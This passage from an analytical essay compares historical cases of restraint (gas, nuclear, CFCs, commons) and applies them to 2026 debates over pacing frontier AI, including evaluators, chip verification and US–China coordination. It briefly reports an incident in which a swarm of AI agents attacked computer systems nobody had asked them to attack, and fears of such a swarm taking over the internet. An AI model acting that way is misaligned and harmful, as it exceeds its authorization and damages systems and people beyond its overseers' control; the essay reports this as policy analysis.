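Some projects on Maas's list ended because of treaties or fear of the risks, and others because of cost, office politics or bad luck. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for thousands of years because nobody had thought of it. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to their seeming less manly than petrol cars, but their batteries were also far worse than a tank of petrol. Cases like these show that technology does not follow a fixed timetable, but not that people can resist a technology that would give them a decisive advantage.

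### Two kinds of selection bias

Selection bias arises when the way people find cases makes some outcomes more likely to appear than others. Maas points out that it can hide restraint, because people remember the weapons that armies used better than the designs that were abandoned. Observers may also decide afterwards that an abandoned technology would never have worked, and so stop counting its abandonment as restraint.

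There is also a bias in the opposite direction. AI Impacts and Maas searched for technologies that people held back from, so their lists cannot show how often people hold back. If people resisted 20 of 200 tempting technologies, a researcher who found 15 of the 20 would have an impressive list but could not tell from it that the success rate was 10%. Such lists also cannot show what caused restraint, because strong norms, for example, might be present in nearly every success and nearly every failure. The studies of shared resources that tested Ostrom's principles were better designed in this respect because they included failures.

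The record of treaties is also biased. Governments are more willing to ban weapons they do not much want, and secret violations, like the Soviet biological weapons programme, can go uncounted for years.

### Ten cases compared

The table sets the failures beside the nuclear, biological, ozone, commons and factory cases. The entries are rough judgements.

| Case | Result | Number of actors | Visibility of cheating | Gain from cheating | Substitutes | Penalties | Agreement on the harm |
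|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas, 1899–1915 | Failed | 27 signatories | High once used | High, for a few months | Few in trench warfare | None in the treaty; slow retaliation | Weak |
| Gas in Europe, 1939–45 | Held | A few main powers | High once used | Low if the enemy replied | Ordinary bombs and shells | Fast retaliation | Fairly strong |
| Battleships, 1922–36 | Held, then ended | 5 states | High | Moderate | Cruisers and carriers | None in the treaty | Agreed on cost, not on fair shares |
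| MIRVs, 1969–72 | No limit agreed | 2 states | High for tests, low afterwards | High | More missiles, at greater cost | None | Weak |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Mostly held | 191 states | Moderate | High for threatened states | Protection by an ally | Sanctions, loss of allies | Fairly strong |
| Biological weapons | Mostly held, with one huge breach | Nearly all states | Low | Low for most | Nuclear weapons, for a few | Mainly disgrace | Strong |
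| CFCs | Held | All UN members | High | Low once substitutes were cheap | Good | Trade ban | Strong by 1988 |
| Pastures at Törbel | Held | About 600 villagers | High | Moderate | Few | Fines | Strong |
| Fishing at Mawelle | Failed | 20 nets, later 108 | High | High for each new owner | Few | A law that officials did not enforce | Fairly strong |
| Factory hours | Held | Many mills | Low until 1850, then higher | Moderate | Faster machines | Fines | Disputed |

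The agreements that held differ from those that failed most clearly in whether cheating carried a penalty. In five of the six that held or mostly held, a cheat could expect punishment or quick retaliation, and in the four that failed it could not. The exception among the six is the agreement on biological weapons, where most governments had little to gain from cheating. Where agreements held, then, those able to cheat expected to lose by it, either because others would punish them or because they had little to gain.

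Visibility helps only if someone is able and willing to act on what they see. Everyone at Mawelle could count the nets, and the whole world learned about the gas attack at Ypres, but both agreements still failed. The number of actors matters less than one might expect, since two governments failed to limit MIRVs while almost 200 gave up CFCs. Not everyone had to agree about the harm, either. Many mill owners never accepted that long hours needed a law, but Parliament could overrule them. No parliament can overrule states, but the trade ban on CFCs shows that they can sometimes create a penalty themselves.

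Substitutes can support an agreement or undermine it, depending on whether they are harmless or cause much the same harm as the things they replace. Replacement chemicals made it easier to give up CFCs, but cruisers gave navies another way to race.

Ten cases can prove very little. If a coin toss decided whether each of the six traits was present in each case, and the traits had no effect on the result, there would still be about a 29% chance that at least one trait matched the result in eight or more of the ten cases. The cases are also not independent, since armies in 1939 remembered 1915. And whoever fills in the table already knows how each case ended, which makes it tempting to call the gain from cheating "low" wherever nobody cheated.

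### When an inevitability claim is strong

Tentatively, these cases suggest that a claim that competition will defeat restraint is strong when four conditions hold together:

1. Whoever breaks ranks first gains a large advantage before the others can respond.
2. No less harmful alternative would provide most of that advantage.
3. Rivals cannot detect a breach in time, or nobody is both able and willing to punish it.
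4. One defector is enough to bring about the outcome.

The use of gas in 1915 met all four conditions. By 1939 the first no longer held, because every major army could protect its troops and strike back, though many people still expected gas to be used again. Preparations like these can weaken a claim of inevitability that was once strong. Britain's 38 million masks gave Germany less to gain from dropping gas on British cities, and may be part of why it never did.

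## The claim that AI development cannot be slowed

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". His company, Anthropic, is a frontier developer (one that trains the most capable AI models of its time). Most of the essay is about how dangerous such models could become. By September he was arguing that developers had to slow down.

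The January argument has four premises:

1. The recipe is simple, so powerful AI almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power.
2. If one company does not build it, others will do so "nearly as fast".
3. If every company in the democracies stopped or slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going.
4. Nobody has a meaningful way to enforce an agreement with those countries.

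Apart from the point about the recipe, this is the standard argument for inevitability applied to AI. Amodei named enforcement as the thing that could change the outcome, so the argument is conditional even though it sounds unconditional. He also wrote that powerful AI was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor", which is a claim about whether AI arrives, not how fast.

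Amodei did see a way to "a slight moderation". Democracies would hold autocracies back for a few years by denying them advanced chips and the machines that make them. The democracies could then "spend" this lead on building AI more carefully, while a common legal framework restrained the race between their own companies. But American policymakers had largely rejected even these measures, and Amodei blamed the trillions of dollars a year that AI could earn.

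### From January to November

In June, Amodei called for the government to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed. John Schulman,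 the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helped to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary, which is valuable in an assurance game.

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that two things had changed his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. And in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

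- Embedded evaluators: each frontier developer gives independent experts roughly the access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
- Democratic coordination: developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments.
- Global coordination: democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible and they can verify compliance.

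Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Amodei's rivals responded quickly to his essay. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns an AI lab, posted "Dario is right" about an hour after it appeared. He had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed ninety minutes after Musk's post, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

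On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on "Super Intelligence" at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord is voluntary and creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), though *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The commitments concern oversight, not the speed of development.

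The White House also took steps that month to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline can prevent misunderstandings, but it does not limit what either side builds. The dialogue on nuclear risks promised at the Shenzhen summit in November still has no date. If these governments move so slowly on nuclear weapons, where they have decades of treaties to build on, limits on AI are unlikely to come quickly.

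*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) set out five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing. Anthropic had also decided on its own to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. According to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), the run will start in January instead of November to allow time for security work.

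### What Amodei revised

The biggest change is in how much slowing Amodei wants. In January he hoped for a slight moderation, and in September he wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Whether this contradicts the January essay depends on what "substantially" meant there. A two-year delay would be substantial by most standards, especially if critical capabilities would otherwise arrive within two or three years.

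He also became more hopeful about China. In January he did not see how anyone could convince authoritarian countries to stop. In September he ranked possible agreements by difficulty, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported. The easiest would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still. He argued that each side would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but let each country keep its deterrent.

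In a third change, Anthropic accepted some limits without waiting for others, nine months after it dropped its promise to pause alone if its safety measures fell short.

Other parts of his position have stayed the same. In the November essay he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. He still supports chip export controls, and he still thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, the same reasoning he used for the buffer in January.

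Both of his stated reasons for changing his mind are about danger. Neither is evidence that the recipe has become more complicated or that agreements have become easier to enforce. He also said a pause in 2023 would have made "little sense" because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about safety, which is an objection to the value of a pause, not its feasibility. He raised his estimate of the risk from racing, which can be enough to move the players from Table A to Table B in the race argument's payoff tables.

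### A simple recipe with a scarce ingredient

The first premise is largely right. If companies can rediscover a rival's methods as quickly as DeepSeek rediscovered OpenAI's, keeping methods secret will not slow AI development for long.

But the recipe also requires enormous computing power, and few companies can supply the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced ones, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. A government that wants to slow AI can therefore try to control the hardware instead of the ideas. Amodei's own plan for chip controls depends on this, so the first premise supports his conclusion less than it seems to.

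Controls on hardware would slow progress but not stop it. Suppose that additional hardware multiplies the effective computing power behind the best models by 4.5 each year, and that better algorithms multiply it by 3. Together they multiply it by 13.5. If governments froze the stock of hardware, one year's progress would take

ln(13.5) / ln(3) ≈ 2.4 years.

If automated research raised the contribution of algorithms from 3 to 10, a year's progress would take only about 1.7 years under the same freeze. Automated research therefore makes chip limits less effective, though this calculation leaves out the chips that researchers need to test new algorithms.

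*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that two of America's most capable models went offline worldwide for 18 days in June because of the US government. This is good evidence that a government can interrupt the use of a frontier model, but weaker evidence that it can slow development, because a company can keep training new models while its old ones are offline.

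### Would other companies continue?

The best evidence against the second premise is that leaders of four of the largest AI developers said in their replies on 12 September that they favoured a slower pace. If they meant it, each would be willing to slow down if the others did, and with so few companies at the frontier, they might be able to coordinate a slowdown.

However, a company gives up almost nothing by posting on social media. Leicht and Singer (2026) pointed out in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that the companies had not agreed on what pacing means. It could mean limiting what models can do, computing power, or how much a company spends on developing new systems compared with running existing ones. Leicht also noted that not every frontier developer supported pacing, and that a single major defector would leave almost as much risk. A company that is behind has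 the most to gain from defecting, as in the models of unequal rivals.

Altman went further than a post on one point, saying that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. In November, Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with its own embedded evaluators. Evaluators can tell rivals whether a company is keeping its promises, though they do not slow development themselves.

The companies' reliance on one another is also an argument for a law that would bind every competitor. Amodei is asking for one, as the Staffordshire potters did. In mid-September, though, Leicht thought Congress was unlikely to act in time, and Trump had indicated he was not interested in slowing AI down.

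### Antitrust law

American antitrust law makes coordination harder because it forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support.

Six days after his essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The suit shows that even talking about restraint carries a legal risk, whether or not the subscribers win. Companies that hold back therefore face a possible penalty on top of the commercial losses they already expect.

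People disagree about how much antitrust law hinders work on AI safety. Altman said OpenAI did not need an antitrust exemption before working on safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and argued that safety talks could take place without one. An exemption could be dangerous if companies used it to discuss prices or keep out newcomers.

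Antitrust law mainly restricts private agreements. It does not prevent a company from delaying its own model, as Anthropic did, and it would not prevent Congress from imposing the same delay on every company. It therefore gives little reason to think that slowing AI is impossible, though it is a reason to do so through legislation.

### China and the size of the lead

China's government rejected the September proposal, and its foreign ministry called Amodei's appeal "fearmongering", which supports the third premise. Singer thought the reply partly reflected fierce opposition to any American attempt to contain China's economy. Singer also thought China might change its position if its own companies' models showed signs of catastrophic risk.

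The size of the American lead matters because Amodei treats it as the limit on how far democracies can slow down alone. Anthropic calls the democracies' lead in computing power substantial. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China, but warns that sources define a data centre differently. The number of data centres is also a poor guide to the chips inside them.

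The American lead in models is much shorter. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, and they were some months behind the best American models. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run the models. Comparisons of public models may understate the lead, since American companies have stronger models they have not released.

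If the lead is six months, Amodei's rule allows a slowdown of six months, not the extra year or two he hopes for. But the rule assumes that China's progress does not depend on America's. Suppose that each month of American delay also costs Chinese developers a fraction f of a month, because they have fewer results to copy. An American delay of D months then shrinks a lead of L months by (1 − f)D, so the longest delay that keeps America ahead is

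D = L / (1 − f).

With a six-month lead, the United States could slow down by a year if f is one half, but by only six months if f is zero. Nobody knows the value of f, but it is probably above zero, because Chinese companies have often learned from American models. Stricter chip controls could also lengthen the lead.

Open-weight models strengthen the third premise in one respect. Once a developer has published a model, no government can recall it, so a dangerous capability could spread worldwide a few months after it first appears at the frontier. Slowing frontier development would still delay that spread.

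Bauschard questions whether losing the lead would be so disastrous. Amodei wrote that if China led in AI, it could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard replies that drones also require factories, minerals, energy and trained soldiers, and that one country can lead in models while another leads in robotics. He also finds it inconsistent to warn that AI may escape human control and then assume that China's AI would obey its government. This objection is only partly fair, because Amodei did say that Chinese projects would run that risk too. But if the main danger is loss of control, a Chinese government that understood the danger would have its own reasons to slow down.

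*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), by Salib and Simon Goldstein, argues that China will not sign an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a mutual deal. The first claim is hard to reconcile with Amodei's plan, which seeks cooperation while keeping export controls in place. If the controls are permanent, China gains little by agreeing. If the United States offered to relax them in return for verified limits, they could become a bargaining tool, much as access to trade did in the ozone treaty. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also supports export controls, but in *On The Adolescence of Technology* he objected to the January essay's aggressively adversarial framing.

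### How rivals could check limits on AI

The fourth premise combines two problems, detecting a violation and punishing it. How hard detection is depends on what the agreement limits.

A cap on the total number of chips is the easiest limit to check. Suppose a large training run needs 100,000 chips, and each uses 1.5 kilowatts including cooling. The site would draw 150 megawatts, about as much as 125,000 American homes, and be hard to hide from satellites or the local power company. A government could try to hide the chips by spreading them over 100 sites that each draw 1.5 megawatts, about as much as an ordinary large building. But the chips would then have to exchange data over long distances, which would slow training, and inspectors could still compare the number of chips they found with the manufacturer's sales.

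A limit on how companies use their chips is harder to check, because a data centre can switch from serving customers to running experiments and look the same from outside. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is harder still to check, because an inspector would have to know which model was helping with which research. Embedded evaluators might be able to tell, since they would have access to a company's records and staff. It is hard to imagine China or the United States giving the other's inspectors that access to its leading laboratories.

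Singer describes the science of verification as "nascent" and says it is not yet clear what is technically possible. The employees who signed the July statement also wrote that the world lacks the necessary tools. This supports the fourth premise as of 2026, but research and money could change that. Governments failed to limit missiles with several warheads while flight tests could still reveal them, which shows the risk of waiting too long. Waiting may carry a similar risk with chips, which are easier to track as they leave the factory than to find years later.

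Punishing violations is a separate problem. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who finds that an AI company has broken a promise can embarrass it today, but cannot fine it or stop a training run. Amodei's November proposals would partly address this by letting the government block a dangerous model's release and its use inside the company.

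### Doubts about the companies' motives

David Sacks, an investor and former Trump official, responded to the September essay by daring Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. "If you don't, we'll know this was just another ...", he wrote. Regulatory capture is when an industry gets regulators to serve its interests, for instance through rules that small competitors cannot afford to follow. Sacks also pointed to the argument that slowing down lets adversaries catch up.

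Daring a company to slow down alone is a fair test of its sincerity only for some kinds of slowdown. A company in a prisoner's dilemma can sincerely want a rule for everyone and still be unwilling to follow it alone, as the potters were. But a company can take steps on its own when they require little sacrifice, and it is more believable if it does. Anthropic's waiting period and training delay partly meet the dare.

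Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, took nearly the opposite view of regulation from Sacks but was just as suspicious. He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but wrote that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies can profit from. He therefore did not want the industry to regulate itself. Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei called for it to slow down, and the company did not delay its plans to go public. OpenAI did delay its own offering, and Altman said the company had too much safety work to do.

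A company in the lead may well want to freeze the race while it is ahead. That motive cannot explain why OpenAI, which Karpf thought was losing to Anthropic, also agreed. All the established companies might still benefit from rules that keep out newcomers, so the details of the rules matter. A waiting period that applies only to the most capable models would burden the leaders most, while an expensive licence for every developer would protect them from newcomers.

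Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading after the November essay, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. If investors had expected Anthropic to lose much business because of the delay, the price should have fallen. They may have thought that caution would attract customers, or that the delay was too small to matter, but one morning's trading is too little evidence to tell which.

### Promised and measured slowing

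In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, used a model of how AI systems speed up AI research to estimate how much Anthropic's measures would slow AI development. The table gives the model's median estimates, which are very uncertain.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Under way at Anthropic | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |
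| 14-day waiting period | Anthropic is trying it as an experiment | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can automate nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90 day waiting period | Amodei's proposal for a law | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months for the same two milestones |

The training delay has such a small effect because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to each new generation of models. Both versions delay the first milestone by roughly one waiting period and the second by roughly two. The estimates assume that developers maintain the waiting period throughout the rapid advance. The estimate for the longer version also assumes that the policy starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. If developers could exempt minor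 updates, they might avoid much of the delay.

These are forecasts from a model, not measurements. Slower growth in capabilities on a fixed set of tests, for example, would show that AI had slowed. Eleven weeks passed between Amodei's two essays, too short a time to distinguish a slower trend from the usual gaps between model releases. The other commitments contain nothing to measure, since the July statement is a request for tools and the White House accord covers audits and oversight.

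The events of 2026 show that leading developers are willing to call for a slowdown and that one of them will accept a small delay on its own, but they do not yet show that anyone can slow all frontier AI development by a year.

### The case for a full halt

Some critics think Amodei still asks for far too little. Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without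 losing.

This plan answers the objection that a pause simply hands the lead to China, because the pause ends if China refuses to cooperate. How much of its lead America would lose depends on how long the talks take. If the lead is six months and Chinese developers do not slow down, nine months of talks would leave America three months behind. A pause might also make China less willing to compromise, if its leaders thought they could catch up by prolonging the talks. But Nixon's unilateral decision to give up biological weapons helped produce a treaty, even though the Soviet Union then broke it.

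Senator Bernie Sanders has also pushed for a pause, and would make the most advanced AI illegal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticises the strategy that Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which Anthropic stays near the front and gets other companies to copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz argues that by racing towards superintelligence, Anthropic also encourages the others to do so. Amodei weakens the case for staying in front by conceding that being ahead speeds up the field, and that a company can influence its rivals from second place, though less strongly.

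Lifland and Amodei agree about much of the January argument. Both think that American restraint alone cannot last long, and both want an agreement with China. They differ mainly on how much time safety research needs. A modest slowdown at home might provide one or two years, if the estimate of the lead happens to be right. Only an enforceable agreement could provide ten, so if the research needs that long, whether the argument holds depends on the fourth premise.

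### The historical conditions applied to AI

In the historical cases, four conditions together made it likely that competition would defeat restraint. How far AI meets them depends on how much restraint people are asking for.

The first condition is that whoever stops complying first gains a large advantage before the others can respond. AI meets this condition for a long halt but probably not for a short delay. A company that ignored a 14-day waiting period would gain about two weeks with each new model, and its rivals could soon do the same. A state that secretly broke a five-year halt might gain far more, especially if its AI systems could improve themselves quickly.

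The second condition is that no less harmful alternative would provide most of the advantage. AI mostly fails to meet this condition for companies, because they can get most of the advantage by selling their existing models to many more customers. Berkowitz described the choice as between "historic riches and slightly less historic riches". AI may well meet the condition for governments. Their armed forces can also get a great deal out of existing models, but they may not settle for them if they believe a rival will soon have something overwhelmingly better.

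The third condition is that rivals cannot detect a breach in time, or that nobody is both able and willing to punish it. This is currently true within the United States, but only because Congress has not passed a law. The government could impose fines, and the 18-day interruption in June suggests that it can also take models offline. The condition holds much more firmly between the United States and China, because they have no agreement to enforce and the methods for checking one are still immature. The United States could punish a breach by restricting chip exports, but it is already using much of that power to hold China back.

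The last condition is that a single defector can bring about the outcome. This is false for the pace of AI, because if the leaders slow down and a company six months behind does not, the most advanced systems still arrive later than they would have. It may be true for a catastrophe, since one badly controlled system could cause it. A slowdown that most developers join can therefore gain time, but that time has to be used to build defences that still work when the last developer catches up.
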